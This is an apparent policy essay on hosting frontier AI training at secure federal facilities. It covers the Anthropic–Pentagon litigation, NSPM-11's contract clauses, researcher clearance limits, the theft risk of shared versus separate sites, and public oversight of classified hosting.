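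The courts have disagreed about the government's actions. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different law, with one judge dissenting. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court required only a reasonable concern about unreliability, even if the company had no hostile intent.

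Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Whatever the outcome, a lawsuit can outlast a training run, and the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

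### What NSPM-11 covers

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while these cases were under way. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes it as a response to the dispute. In section 2(c), Trump tells defense and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their staff depend on for missions. The agencies must also ensure that no company can make major changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

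Under Section 3(b), officials must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. This includes work the companies do as subcontractors. An agency may grant a waiver for up to a year, for instance to keep sharing threat intelligence with a company, but a developer could not rely on a waiver for a training project that lasts longer than that.

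Neither section mentions leases. Section 3(b) uses standard government purchasing terms, termination for default (the supplier broke its contract) and termination for convenience (the government no longer wants the contract). A company that rents federal land and sells nothing to national security agencies therefore appears to fall outside both sections. Section 2(c) could apply if the tenant paid part of its rent by supplying computing for military missions.

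A hosting contract is more exposed to termination than a lease. Because section 3(b) concerns a company's conduct, a dispute over a model that the military uses could also end a separate agreement to host the company's training. But a lease can be revocable too. The law on leasing military land, for example, normally requires that the armed forces be able to revoke a lease at any time, although the military can waive this requirement in the public interest.

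The best protection for a developer is a contract that separates hosting from sales to the government. It could give the developer enough notice to finish a training run, let it remove its weights, and require the host to delete any remaining copies. It should also set compensation in advance, because a company that wins a contract claim against the federal government usually gets money rather than an order to continue the contract. A second site elsewhere would give more protection, but it would cost more and add another place to guard.

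Private premises do not remove the danger entirely. In February, Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, are Pentagon contractors. The formal designation that followed was narrower, and Microsoft concluded it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. The California court found the broader ban unlawful.

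### Who gets a place

Commercial ties have already influenced whose models run on classified systems. In July 2025 four developers won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, but in February 2026 Claude was still the only one of their models on classified networks. A defense official told Defense One (2026) that a key reason was that Claude ran easily on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud program. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Claude's advantage partly to a 2013 partnership between Amazon and the intelligence agencies.

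The advantage did not last, since the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies by May. In NSPM-11, Trump criticized "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to quickly adopt models from several suppliers. The government can host many companies' finished models, but one frontier developer's training could fill a whole facility, and its rivals might wait years for another.

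Smaller firms would also have trouble with the fixed costs. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified work. If vetting, legal work and a separate network cost a hypothetical $30 million regardless of a company's size, they would take 1 percent of a $3 billion budget but 30 percent of a $100 million one.

A firm without a frontier model has little need for SL5 protection, so being shut out of an SL5 facility does not by itself harm it. It is harmed if the facility also offers cheap power or scarce chips. The government could avoid this by charging market prices for computing and subsidizing only the extra security. It could also give places to the models whose theft would do the most damage, regardless of the developer's size.

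AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes a much stricter rule. Public research institutions would own and operate every data center on federal land, and nobody could use those data centers for weapons research or the defense industry. This would prevent a public subsidy from favoring one company over another, but it would also rule out using federal land to protect commercial models.

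Rivals might agree to share a site if the operator kept them apart. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from Amazon, which has invested in both. Still, one tenant might learn something from another's deliveries or power use, such as when a large training run had started. Separate buildings and entrances would hide some of this, and the operator could keep each tenant's power data private.

### Which researchers could work there

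A facility that required security clearances would exclude many researchers, because foreign citizens generally can't get clearances. The government occasionally gives a foreign citizen with rare expertise limited access to classified information, but this exception is too narrow for staffing a research team.

There is no good public count of foreign citizens at the frontier developers. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the Paulson Institute's former think tank MacroPolo, provides the nearest figures. It covers researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, about 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures suggest that a citizenship rule could exclude a large share of the best researchers. The size of that share is uncertain because many of those who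 studied abroad may since have become US citizens, and researchers who publish at the conference may differ from the staff of a frontier developer.

The effect depends on how many people need to enter the protected area. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them foreign citizens. If everyone needed a clearance, the developer would have to replace or reassign all 300. If only 50 people needed direct access to the weights and the same share were foreign, 15 would be affected. The other researchers could query the model from outside the weight enclave, as the draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows. Even 15 people could be hard to replace if they included the engineers who understood the training system best.

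At a facility without classified information, the government could instead help vet foreign staff individually, looking at their contacts, finances and family ties abroad. Some would still fail, and officials might struggle to check records in a hostile country, but a researcher from an allied country would have a chance of passing.

A government hosting contract could also make it legal for a site to hire only US citizens. US law generally forbids larger employers to reject permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum because of their citizenship, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A private SL5 site that adopted a citizens-only rule on its own could break this law. The government should decide whether it needs such a rule before putting one in a hosting contract.

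### One site or five

If five developers share a site, a single break-in or fire could affect them all. How much this matters depends on the kind of loss.

In the earlier example, each of five separate sites had a 5 percent chance of a theft. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses its model is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6 percent.

The chance that all five developers lose their models at separate sites is only about 1 in 3 million. At a shared site where one successful attack exposes everything, the chance of losing one model is the same as the chance of losing all five. If better guarding cut that chance to 2 percent, a theft of any kind would be much less likely than at separate sites, but a theft of all five models would be far more likely.

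The comparison depends on how much worse it is to lose all five models than to lose one. The table shows how risky the shared site could be before its expected damage exceeded that of the five separate sites. In the second and third rows, the damage from losing two, three or four models is assumed to grow in proportion to their number.

| Damage from losing all five, compared with losing one | Highest chance of loss at which the shared site is no worse |
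|---|---|
| The same | 22.6% |
| Five times as great | 5% |
| Twenty times as great | 1.25% |

Theft may be closer to the first row. A foreign state that has stolen one frontier model can already use it for cyberattacks or weapons research, and a second model with similar abilities may add little. A shared site could then be safer even if it attracted stronger attacks. This would not hold if the models had very different abilities, or if a thief could combine research secrets from several developers.

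An accident is closer to the case in the last row. If one data center fails, its customers can switch to another developer's model, but if five fail together, they may have no alternative. The same applies to sabotage or a missile attack. Services that people depend on should therefore run at several sites, while models that need secrecy more than constant availability are better suited to a single site.

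An insider could cause either kind of loss. A guard or engineer with access to every building could reach all five models, so shared staff would weaken the protection that separate networks provide. The operator could limit most workers to one building and require two people from different employers for work on shared systems. Each developer could also keep an encrypted backup of its weights in another vault, with the key at a third site. The backup would preserve the weights after a fire but would not replace the lost computers.

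### Secrecy and public oversight

Much of what the public knows about the private data centers on federal land comes from permits, tax negotiations and local meetings. A classified facility could leave a much smaller public record. Legislators might not know which models it held, courts might see only part of the evidence in a dispute, and outside researchers could not test an unreleased model.

Hosting also removes the developer as a potential source of warnings. Anthropic can detect harmful use of its commercial models and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' requests, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that Anthropic cannot see them. If an agency misused the model, the company might never find out.

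Civil liberties groups have criticized NSPM-11 for weakening oversight. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that came with a separate framework of rules. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says that the framework banned some uses, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards, and that the new memorandum has no equivalent. EPIC also objects that the new memorandum refers to the rights of "American citizens" when constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country.

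The administration answers that elected and appointed officials should control military AI. In section 2(d), Trump bars agencies from using American AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. Secrecy also has a practical purpose, because a public description of a facility's defenses would help the spies those defenses are meant to stop.

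This is a good reason to keep a private company from having final authority over military operations, but it does not explain how anyone outside the chain of command would discover a violation. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the civil liberties commitments among the clearest in any US AI policy document, but notes that they have no dedicated oversight body or reporting requirement. Under section 3(b), agencies must report contract waivers to two White House advisers but have no similar duty to tell Congress.

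Congress can still investigate, since its intelligence and armed services committees can receive classified briefings. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for hearings on NSPM-11. Judges can also review secret programs, though they may defer to the government. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

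Much of the information needed for oversight would not help anyone steal a model. The government could publish the cost of the subsidy, the companies that receive it and the rules for granting places. It could also publish the number of serious security failures once they had been fixed. AI Now wants monthly transparency reports for every project on federal land. For a facility that trains commercial models, a public report could also give the total computing used and confirm that independent testers had examined each model. The testers could query the model from inside the protected network without seeing its weights, and publish their findings after officials had removed details that would help an attacker. Military uses would need a separate classified report, which Congress could require by law.
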